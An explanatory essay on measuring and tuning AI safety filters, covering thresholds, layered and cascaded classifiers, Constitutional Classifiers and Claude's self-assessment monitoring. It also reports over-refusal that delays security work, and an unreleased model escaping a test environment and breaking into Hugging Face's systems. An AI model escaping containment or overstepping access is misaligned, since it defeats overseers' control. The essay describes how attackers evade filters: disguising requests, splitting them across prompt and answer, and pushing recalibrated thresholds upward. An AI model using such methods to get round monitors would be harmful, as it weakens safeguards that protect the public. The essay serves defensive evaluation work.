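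Lower targets remain difficult even with exact methods. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) set thresholds on 10,000 images for a detector that checks whether an image came from a particular AI generator. With that many images, a threshold set for 0.5% will usually have a true rate between about 0.37% and 0.65%. A threshold set for 0.1% depends on only the ten highest scores, and its true rate will usually be between about 0.05% and 0.18%.

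Testing such a threshold on more data gives a better estimate of its true rate but doesn't bring that rate closer to the target. To bring it closer, the operator has to set the threshold again on a larger sample, which helps only if the sample resembles the traffic. More Dolly prompts, for example, would not have made the thresholds in *Beyond AUROC* right for ToxicChat.

### When harmless traffic changes

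A filter's overall false positive rate is an average over different kinds of harmless content. Suppose it flags 5% of harmless requests to review code and 0.2% of everything else harmless. If code reviews make up 2% of harmless traffic, the overall rate is about 0.3%. If a new group of customers raises that share to 10%, the overall rate more than doubles, to about 0.7%, even though the filter and its threshold haven't changed.

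Entirely new kinds of content can hurt performance more. Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that were missing from their detectors' training data. False positive rates then ranged from 12% to 92% across six models. On one model, AUROC was 0.27, meaning a harmless item usually scored higher than a harmful one. Changes in harmless traffic can therefore raise the false positive rate and also make a model worse at separating harmful from harmless content, which no threshold would fix.

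Chen and colleagues reduced the false positive rate to at most 4.1% with a correction based on labelled samples of 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This is encouraging for operators who know what has changed. However, detectors that learn only from safe examples are unusually sensitive to unfamiliar content, so these figures probably overstate the problem for filters trained on both safe and unsafe examples.

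Operators can notice a rise in false positives fairly easily. Reviewers can count mistaken flags by looking only at the items the filter flagged. When almost all traffic is harmless, that count divided by the number of items the filter checked is close to the false positive rate. Users may also complain about mistaken blocks.

Resetting the threshold on recent harmless traffic restores the false positive rate but can sharply lower detection, as MTK's fall in detection from 96.5% to 57% illustrates. An operator who recalibrates automatically could keep the number of complaints steady for months while the filter caught less and less harmful content.

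Attackers can also exploit automatic recalibration. Axelsson noted that an attacker could gradually train a system that learns from normal behaviour to accept illegitimate activity as normal. A filter that sets its threshold from unreviewed traffic has a similar weakness, because sending it many suspicious-looking messages helps push the threshold up.

### When attackers respond to the filter

People can disguise harmful content to get it past a filter. For the two bell curves with a d′ of 2, a threshold of 2 gives a false positive rate of 2.3% and a detection rate of 50%. If attackers disguise their messages well enough to lower the average harmful score from 2 to 1, detection falls to 16%. The false positive rate stays at 2.3% because harmless users have not changed anything. To get detection back to 50%, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1, which would flag 16% of harmless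 items.

It would be hard to tell from the number of flags that the attackers had adapted. With 1 harmful item in 1,000, the filter would flag about 23,200 items per million before they adapted and 22,900 afterwards. Reviewers would find 159 harmful items among the flags instead of 500, but they would see the same drop if two-thirds of the attackers had gone away. A stable false positive rate therefore doesn't show that the filter still catches the same share of attacks, and a fall in confirmed attacks may mean that it is missing more of them.

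Axelsson reported a case like this from a large evaluation of intrusion detection systems for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Detection rates fell sharply when the systems faced attacks that were new to them, but false alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the harmless background traffic, so the systems might have raised more false alarms in practice. The test used simulated traffic and its data were not available for checking, but it is still a clear example of a fall in detection that the false alarm rate did not reveal.

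Chen and colleagues point out that controlling a detector's false positive rate does not by itself limit the share of harmful items it misses. Every threshold rule that uses only harmless examples has the same limitation.

Attackers also get more than one try. If a filter catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt. But a series of blocked messages also gives the operator a chance to suspend the account.

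*Beyond AUROC* tests detectors on published jailbreaks that were not adjusted to evade them. Tehabsim and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who did adjust to such detectors evaded them. The low detection rates at a 1% budget are therefore probably still higher than a service with determined attackers would achieve.

Tests with adaptive attackers give a better estimate, but only for the methods they include. Yao and Juarez tested their image detector against one attacker who could see only its decisions and another who knew all its parameters. They caution that a detector that survives one powerful attack of the second kind may still fail against others. An operator therefore has to keep measuring detection after launch, by reviewing random samples of the items that passed and by having testers attack the current filter with new methods. Rerunning last year's attacks at the same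 threshold will give last year's detection rate, even if real attackers have changed their methods.

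## Strictness and accuracy in layered AI safeguards

AI companies often combine filters on the prompt and the answer with a later check of the whole conversation. Each added layer changes how often the system blocks harmless content and how often it misses harmful content, so a system with more layers may be better at telling the two apart or may only be stricter.

### Combining two filters

Suppose each of two filters catches 80% of harmful items and flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the system blocks an item when either filter flags it, a harmful item gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the detection rate is 96%. The false positive rate is about 2%. If the system blocks an item only when both filters flag it, the detection rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% and the false positive rate is 0.01%.

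Letting either of two filters block makes the system stricter than one filter alone, while requiring both to agree before blocking makes it more permissive. Discrimination, measured by d′, improves in both cases because the second filter adds new evidence. It rises from 3.2 with one filter to 3.8 when either can block and 4.1 when both must agree.

Independent errors are rare in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) compares layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. But two filters that learned from similar examples tend to have holes in the same places. The table shows the effect of this overlap on the two filters above when either can block an item. It assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width and that the correlation between the two filters' scores is the same for harmful and harmless items.

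| Correlation between scores | False positive rate | Detection, either may block | Detection, one filter with a lower threshold | Detection, average of both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 96% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 91% | 86% | 94% |
| 0.9 | 1.5% | 85% | 84% | 86% |

Each row compares three systems at the same false positive rate. With a correlation of 0.9, adding the second filter raises detection from 80% to 85%, but lowering the original filter's threshold would have raised it to 84%. Four of the five percentage points gained therefore come from extra strictness.

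Averaging the two filters' scores and applying one threshold to the average works best in every row. When either filter can block an item on its own, an item that scores just below both thresholds gets through, even though two scores that close are more suspicious than one.

### When an extra layer is worth adding

An operator can use the same comparison to judge any proposed layer. Let D and F be the detection rate and false positive rate of the existing filter. Suppose the new layer catches a share s of the harmful items that the existing filter misses, and flags a share f of the harmless items that it passes. The combined rates are

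detection rate = D + (1 − D)s

false positive rate = F + (1 − F)f.

The operator could reach the same combined false positive rate by lowering the existing filter's threshold instead of adding a layer. The new layer improves discrimination only if adding it gives a higher detection rate than lowering the threshold would.

Suppose an existing filter catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and a new layer would flag 1% of the remaining harmless items. Lowering the existing filter's threshold until it flags the same total share of harmless items, about 2%, would raise detection to about 87%. To do better than that, the new layer has to catch more than a third of the harmful items that the existing filter misses. A layer that catches 80% of harmful items on its own can fall short. If the existing filter already catches 75 of the 80 that the layer catches in every 100,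 the layer adds only five, and total detection is 85%.

An operator with a fixed limit on false positives can also raise the existing filter's threshold when adding a new layer. If two independent filters of this quality each flag 0.5% of harmless items, the total false positive rate stays at 1% and the pair detects 92% of harmful items, compared with 80% for one filter.

The test does not account for running costs or for attackers who adapt. A layer that examines something different may be worth having even if it adds little against today's attacks, because a new disguise would have to get past both layers. The calculation also leaves out software faults. In a test by Sharma and colleagues, one attack seemed to defeat the whole system, but the cause was an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

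### Cascades

In a cascade, a first stage that uses little compute checks every item and sends suspicious ones to a second stage that is more accurate but uses more compute. Like other systems that require agreement, a cascade blocks an item only if both stages flag it, but its first stage is deliberately strict.

Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. It would be unusable as a blocker on its own. Raising its threshold until it flagged only 0.1% of harmless items would reduce the share of harmful items it catches to about 60%, assuming the scores for harmful and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width. In a cascade, it can keep the low threshold because a false positive at this stage only uses some computing time, and users don't notice it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this to escalating a request to a manager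 instead of declining it.

Suppose the second stage, run on all traffic, would flag 90% of harmful items and 0.1% of harmless ones. The cascade then catches between 88% and 90% of harmful items, depending on how much the two stages' misses overlap. If the first stage uses a twentieth as much compute as the second, the whole cascade uses about 15% as much as running the second stage on everything.

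The second stage's false positive rate is harder to predict, because that stage receives only the items that the first stage escalates. If the 10% of harmless items that the first stage escalates include every one that the second stage would flag, the second stage flags 1% of the harmless items it receives, ten times its rate on all traffic, and the cascade's overall rate stays at 0.1%. If the two stages' errors are independent, the overall rate falls to 0.01%. An operator should therefore measure errors on escalated items when setting the second stage's threshold.

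When an earlier layer blocks items instead of escalating them, the later layer's detection rate also changes, because the harmful items that reach it are those the earlier layer could not recognise. The few harmful answers left for the output filters in Unit 42's test are an example.

### Prompt and image filters in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much two safeguard layers overlap. A prompt layer checks the request before the image model starts, and an image layer checks uploaded and finished images. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, ran them through the model, and used the consensus of ten judgments by an automatic grader to decide which images broke its rules. It then checked which of those images each layer would have stopped. OpenAI separately tested "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before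 it generates an image.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by either layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |

In standard mode, the two layers' errors were slightly correlated. Twenty-seven images got past both of OpenAI's layers, whereas about 20 would have got past independent layers with the same detection rates. The prompt layer caught 69% of the images that the image layer missed, compared with 77% of all forbidden images. Prompts and images are different kinds of evidence, which probably limited the overlap.

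Both layers did worse in thinking mode, but the system as a whole was no less safe. The thinking model often turns a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, so only 6.7% of its images broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. The remaining forbidden images were harder to catch, and the system detected 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in standard mode. Of all generated images, 0.8% were forbidden and undetected in thinking mode, compared with 0.9% in standard mode. Comparing only the detection rates would therefore make thinking mode look more dangerous than it was.

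The card gives no false positive rates, so readers can't tell whether the prompt layer passes the test for an added layer. Lowering the image layer's threshold might have caught many of the same 60 images. The grader found the other 2,427 images from the standard run acceptable, and OpenAI could partly answer the question by publishing how many of them each layer would have blocked. But the prompts behind those images asked for forbidden images, and refusing such a prompt is not clearly a mistake. Measuring the false positive rate that matters to ordinary users would require ordinary prompts.

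### An output check that lost to a lower threshold

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the test. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no judgment a developer describes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari placed it around Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, and used 720 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones. The safe prompts came from XSTest, and the harmful ones came from XSTest and AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests.

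They compared a simple input filter with a tiered system. The tiered system blocks prompts that score 0.90 or more and lets the model answer the rest. If a prompt scores between 0.30 and 0.90, Jev also checks the answer before the user sees it.

| System | Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 527 | 3 |
| Input filter at 0.50 | 17 | 27 |
| Input filter at 0.90 | 47 | 4 |
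| Input filter at 0.90, with output check | 40 | 10 |
| Input filter at 0.765 | 33 | 10 |
| Tiered system with retuned thresholds | 28 | 10 |

Adding the output check stopped seven more answers to harmful prompts and wrongly stopped six more answers to safe ones. Lowering the input threshold from 0.90 to 0.765 also led to six more mistaken refusals, but it stopped 14 more answers to harmful prompts. At these settings, making the existing layer stricter worked better than adding another.

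This is partly because the output check received only the hard cases. It blocked 7 of 36 answers to harmful prompts (19%) and 6 of 43 answers to safe prompts (14%), so it barely distinguished the two groups. That comparison somewhat understates its accuracy, because a prompt labelled harmful can get a harmless answer. One of the researchers read the 13 blocked answers and judged seven harmful and six harmless.

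Retuning all three thresholds together put the tiered system ahead by five prompts, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari chose those thresholds on the same 970 prompts they used to measure the result. When they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts and tested on the rest, the input filter and the tiered system had identical error rates, and the best "tiered" system used no output check. Both also refused 14% of the safe test prompts, although the thresholds had kept refusals within a 10% limit on the prompts used to choose them. The study is too small to rule out a benefit from output checks in general, and a different model or a check that also received the user's prompt might have done better.

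The study also shows why operators should tune a filter inside the system where it will run. Jev's F1 as a prompt classifier was highest at a threshold of 0.60, but the whole system did best with the input filter set at 0.74. The language model refused 193 of the harmful prompts without any filter, so catching those prompts improved Jev's own score but added no protection. Every false positive still denied a user an answer. A higher threshold can therefore be better when the model's own refusals are counted.

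The two results use different versions of F1, which accounts for some of the gap. The figure for prompts is the F1 for the harmful class alone, while the figure for the whole system averages the F1 of both classes, which gives more weight to the 250 safe prompts. That would raise the best threshold even without the model's refusals.

### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters designed to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" lists the kinds of content to allow and to block, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. One classifier checks the user's input, while another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

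Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that prioritized resistance to attack over everything else. They invited 405 people to try to break it, offered rewards of up to $15,000, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Participants were trying to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

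The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This makes the test results hard to interpret, because a filter that refuses nearly half of all traffic will stop many attacks even if its classifier is poor.

An improved version refused about 1.74% of the same service's traffic, and fewer attacks succeeded against it on a sample of the prompts that participants had used. A higher threshold can't explain both changes. If a filter caught 99% of attacks while flagging 44% of harmless items, raising its threshold until it flagged only 1.74% of harmless items would cut its detection rate to about 64%, assuming the scores for attacks and harmless items follow bell curves of equal width. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better discrimination. The size of the improvement is uncertain because participants had aimed their attacks at the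 prototype and couldn't adapt them to the new version.

The best-known figure from this work is lower still, a 0.38 percentage point increase in refusals on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. It comes from classifiers trained with the same improved method but with a constitution covering only chemical weapons. The drop from 1.74% to 0.38% is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers became still better at telling harmful content from harmless content, because a filter that covers fewer kinds of harm has fewer similar but harmless topics to block by mistake. Sharma and colleagues report that the increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

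Sharma and colleagues' other comparisons are better evidence. The chemical weapons classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. They stopped more attacks and added fewer refusals than any of three filters made by prompting a general-purpose model. When the researchers trained classifiers of several sizes, the larger ones caught more attacks at the same false positive rate.

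The thresholds of the input and output classifiers were chosen together, by testing combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system's false positive rate stayed within set limits. One limit was an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat. Choosing the thresholds together avoids letting a layer that adds little protection cause too many of the allowed false positives.

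In a separate breakdown of the prototype's layers, about 14% of attacks in the sample of participants' prompts succeeded against a model with ordinary safety training. That fell to 2% after Sharma and colleagues added the input classifier, and to 0.5% with the output classifier as well. The output classifier thus stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Without the false positive rate at each step, readers can't tell whether a stricter input classifier would have done the same.

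### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploited the use of separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers split a request into pieces that looked harmless, or had the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. Neither the prompt nor the answer looked dangerous on its own. Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

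The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the pair, so Cunningham and colleagues tried a cascade. A first stage about a third the size of the second checked every exchange and escalated about 10% of them. Because it ran on all traffic, the first stage used about 77% of the cascade's computing power.

The final version uses a linear probe of the protected model as its first stage. The probe reads internal activity that the model already produces, so running it adds almost no computation. The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores.

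| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues set the classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, though for the two-stage cascade they did this with the second stage running alone. Matching the systems this way makes differences in strictness less likely to explain the results. The exchange classifier had fewer vulnerabilities per query than the old pair and also refused less production traffic, which suggests that it was better at telling harmful exchanges from harmless ones.

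The counts are small, however. If the two systems had been equally vulnerable, chance alone would have produced a split of the 15 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split that favourable would happen by chance about 4.5% of the time. But that calculation treats every query as a separate attempt by an equally skilled attacker. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed some test questions and rewards during the testing.

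The step from the two-stage cascade to the cascade with the probe is the hardest to judge from the table. The vulnerability rate fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand queries, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. Greater strictness could produce this pattern, and so could chance, since the lower rate is based on one vulnerability.

A test on stored attacks is more informative about the probe. Cunningham and colleagues ran several classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, with every classifier or combination set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe combined with a separate classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and did clearly better than two separate classifiers combined. Combining classifiers should help more when their errors are less correlated, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the separate classifier's scores than the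 two separate classifiers' scores were with each other.

That test has two weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they measured it on, though equal weights did almost as well for the probe. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Matching all the systems on general conversations therefore did not match them on requests from chemists and biologists, who are most likely to be refused by mistake.

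Anthropic announced the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system, based on the 0.38% figure from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with matched thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop 32%. The 2025 figure was also a share of conversations, while the new one is a share of queries. Most of the 87% drop therefore reflects different thresholds, classifiers and ways of counting rather than the new architecture.

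The announcement describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct. If 1 query in 10,000 were a real attempt to get weapons information and the system refused every such query, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

### A model that checks its own conversations

Anthropic added another kind of layer in 2026. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a short hidden instruction that prompts Claude to assess the conversation so far after each of its responses. Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and keeps the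 intermediate results in memory.

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones. The reference labels came from another classifier, a stronger model with detailed instructions, so these figures measure agreement with that classifier. If it identified only 80% of the harmful conversations, and self-assessment flagged none of the others, the true detection rate would be about 62%. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because a harmful conversation that only self-assessment flagged would count as a false positive.

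*每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports results for four model sizes at the same 1% false positive rate. The smallest model caught about 16% of harmful conversations and the largest 96%. Since the false positive rate was fixed, the difference reflects how well the models tell harmful conversations from harmless ones, not how strict they are. But part of the difference may come from larger models sharing more of the reference classifier's judgments, including wrong ones. 凤凰网 notes that Claude learned to assess itself from a stronger model and inherits that model's blind spots.

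In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O'Shei (2026) objects to the lack of separation between the model and its checker. A small external filter may understand less than the main model, but a prompt that got the main model to cooperate has not necessarily fooled the filter. Self-assessment relies on the model that has just cooperated to recognise its mistake. In terms of the earlier formula, self-assessment could have a much lower detection rate on attacks that got past the model than on attacks overall.

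Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so it can't make exactly the same errors as they do. The paper doesn't include a count of the cases that only one method found. A count like OpenAI's "prompt layer only" figure would show how much self-assessment adds.

According to 凤凰网, using self-assessment to block requests live reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can rephrase the request and try again. Anthropic instead uses it in the background. Each night a system groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in a day go to the safety team.

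Grouping flags by account makes a 1% false positive rate much easier to tolerate. Suppose the team looked only at accounts with three or more flags in a day. A harmless account with 20 conversations would reach that number about 0.1% of the time if its false positives were independent. With a 78% detection rate, an account with ten harmful conversations would almost always reach it. But some harmless users' false positives are not independent. A security company that analyses malware all day could collect many mistaken flags, all for the same reason.

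### Sending a flagged request to another model

The response to a flag affects where the threshold should be, because both costs in the cost rule depend on what happens to flagged items. Restated for any response, the rule is to flag an item when

odds that it is harmful > cost of flagging a harmless item / harm prevented by flagging a harmful one.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it sent flagged requests on certain topics to its next-most-capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of simply refusing them. A user whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer, usually a slightly worse one, so a false positive does less harm than it would if the request were refused.

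In the earlier example, 1 item in 1,000 was harmful and a miss was as bad as 100 false positives. The best setting for a filter with a d′ of 3 had a false positive rate of 1.2% and a detection rate of 77%. Suppose that filter refused the requests it flagged. If it instead switched them to another model, and a mistaken switch were only a tenth as bad as a mistaken refusal, the best setting would have a false positive rate of 6.7% and a detection rate of 93%. The same classifier should then flag over five times as many harmless requests.

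Switching models also prevents less harm if the weaker model helps the attacker. If it gives half as much harmful help as the stronger model, the best false positive rate falls to 4.2% and detection falls to 90%. This may be why the response differs by category. According to Anthropic's help page, some requests, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning, are blocked with no fallback to another model.

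Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". It acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not a false positive rate. If each harmless request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger at least once in about 5% of sessions with 50 such requests.

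The average also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. For these testers, an answer from the wrong model was worse than no answer because it could end up in the results for Fable 5. According to a later version of Anthropic's help page, users can now turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

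Anthropic has since changed the filters in both directions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when Fable 5 returned in July 2026, after US export controls had prompted its withdrawal, it had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique that led to the controls in over 99% of cases. That figure is a detection rate for one known technique, and a stricter filter could achieve it as easily as a more accurate one.

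Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The cut could reflect a better classifier, a higher threshold or a narrower definition of what to block. Comparing detection rates on the same harmful biology requests before and after the change would help distinguish these explanations.

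Charging for refusals also makes false positives worse for users, who then pay for a request without getting an answer. The later help page says that Anthropic bills for some requests that it blocks before any output, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It does so only for biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities ("distillation") and the development of frontier language models, where it says its false positive rates are lowest. That restriction is sensible because it limits how often users are charged for requests blocked by mistake.

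### Hidden responses and security teams

At launch, Anthropic planned a different response to requests that could help competitors develop frontier models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's explanation that these safeguards would invisibly make Fable 5 less effective, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's internal activity, instead of switching models. Anthropic wanted to avoid accelerating the actors most willing to break its terms of service, and it expected the safeguards to affect few users.

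Interconnects raised concerns about those few, especially people working to spread and understand AI outside the large companies. Hidden weakening also makes errors harder to measure. Users who get a poor answer may blame the model or themselves instead of complaining, as they could after a refusal, so the operator loses a main source of evidence about false positives. The later help page lists this category among those where a request stops or falls back to another model, which a user can notice.

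Security teams object to visible refusals too. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that filters designed for the general public block legitimate work such as analysing malware, and that the delay matters most during an attack. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to an open-weight model delayed the company's response.

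Bianco adds that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose models that don't refuse. Under the cost rule, a correct block then prevents less harm, which supports a higher threshold. How much higher depends on whether other models can do the same work. Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, and blocking prevents more harm on tasks where that extra capability matters.

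A threshold can't separate a defender from an attacker who sends the same request, because a filter that reads only the text has to give both the same score. Information about who is asking can improve discrimination by separating them. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's self-assessment accepts a tag declaring authorised research on a particular system, after which Claude allows work on that system but still flags attacks on others.

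Exemptions like this need their own checks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters for about 50,000 people on the platforms where contractors rate and talk to Anthropic's models. Many of the outside vendors that vetted these people had weak screening. The setting also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, which should have revealed that nothing was being blocked.
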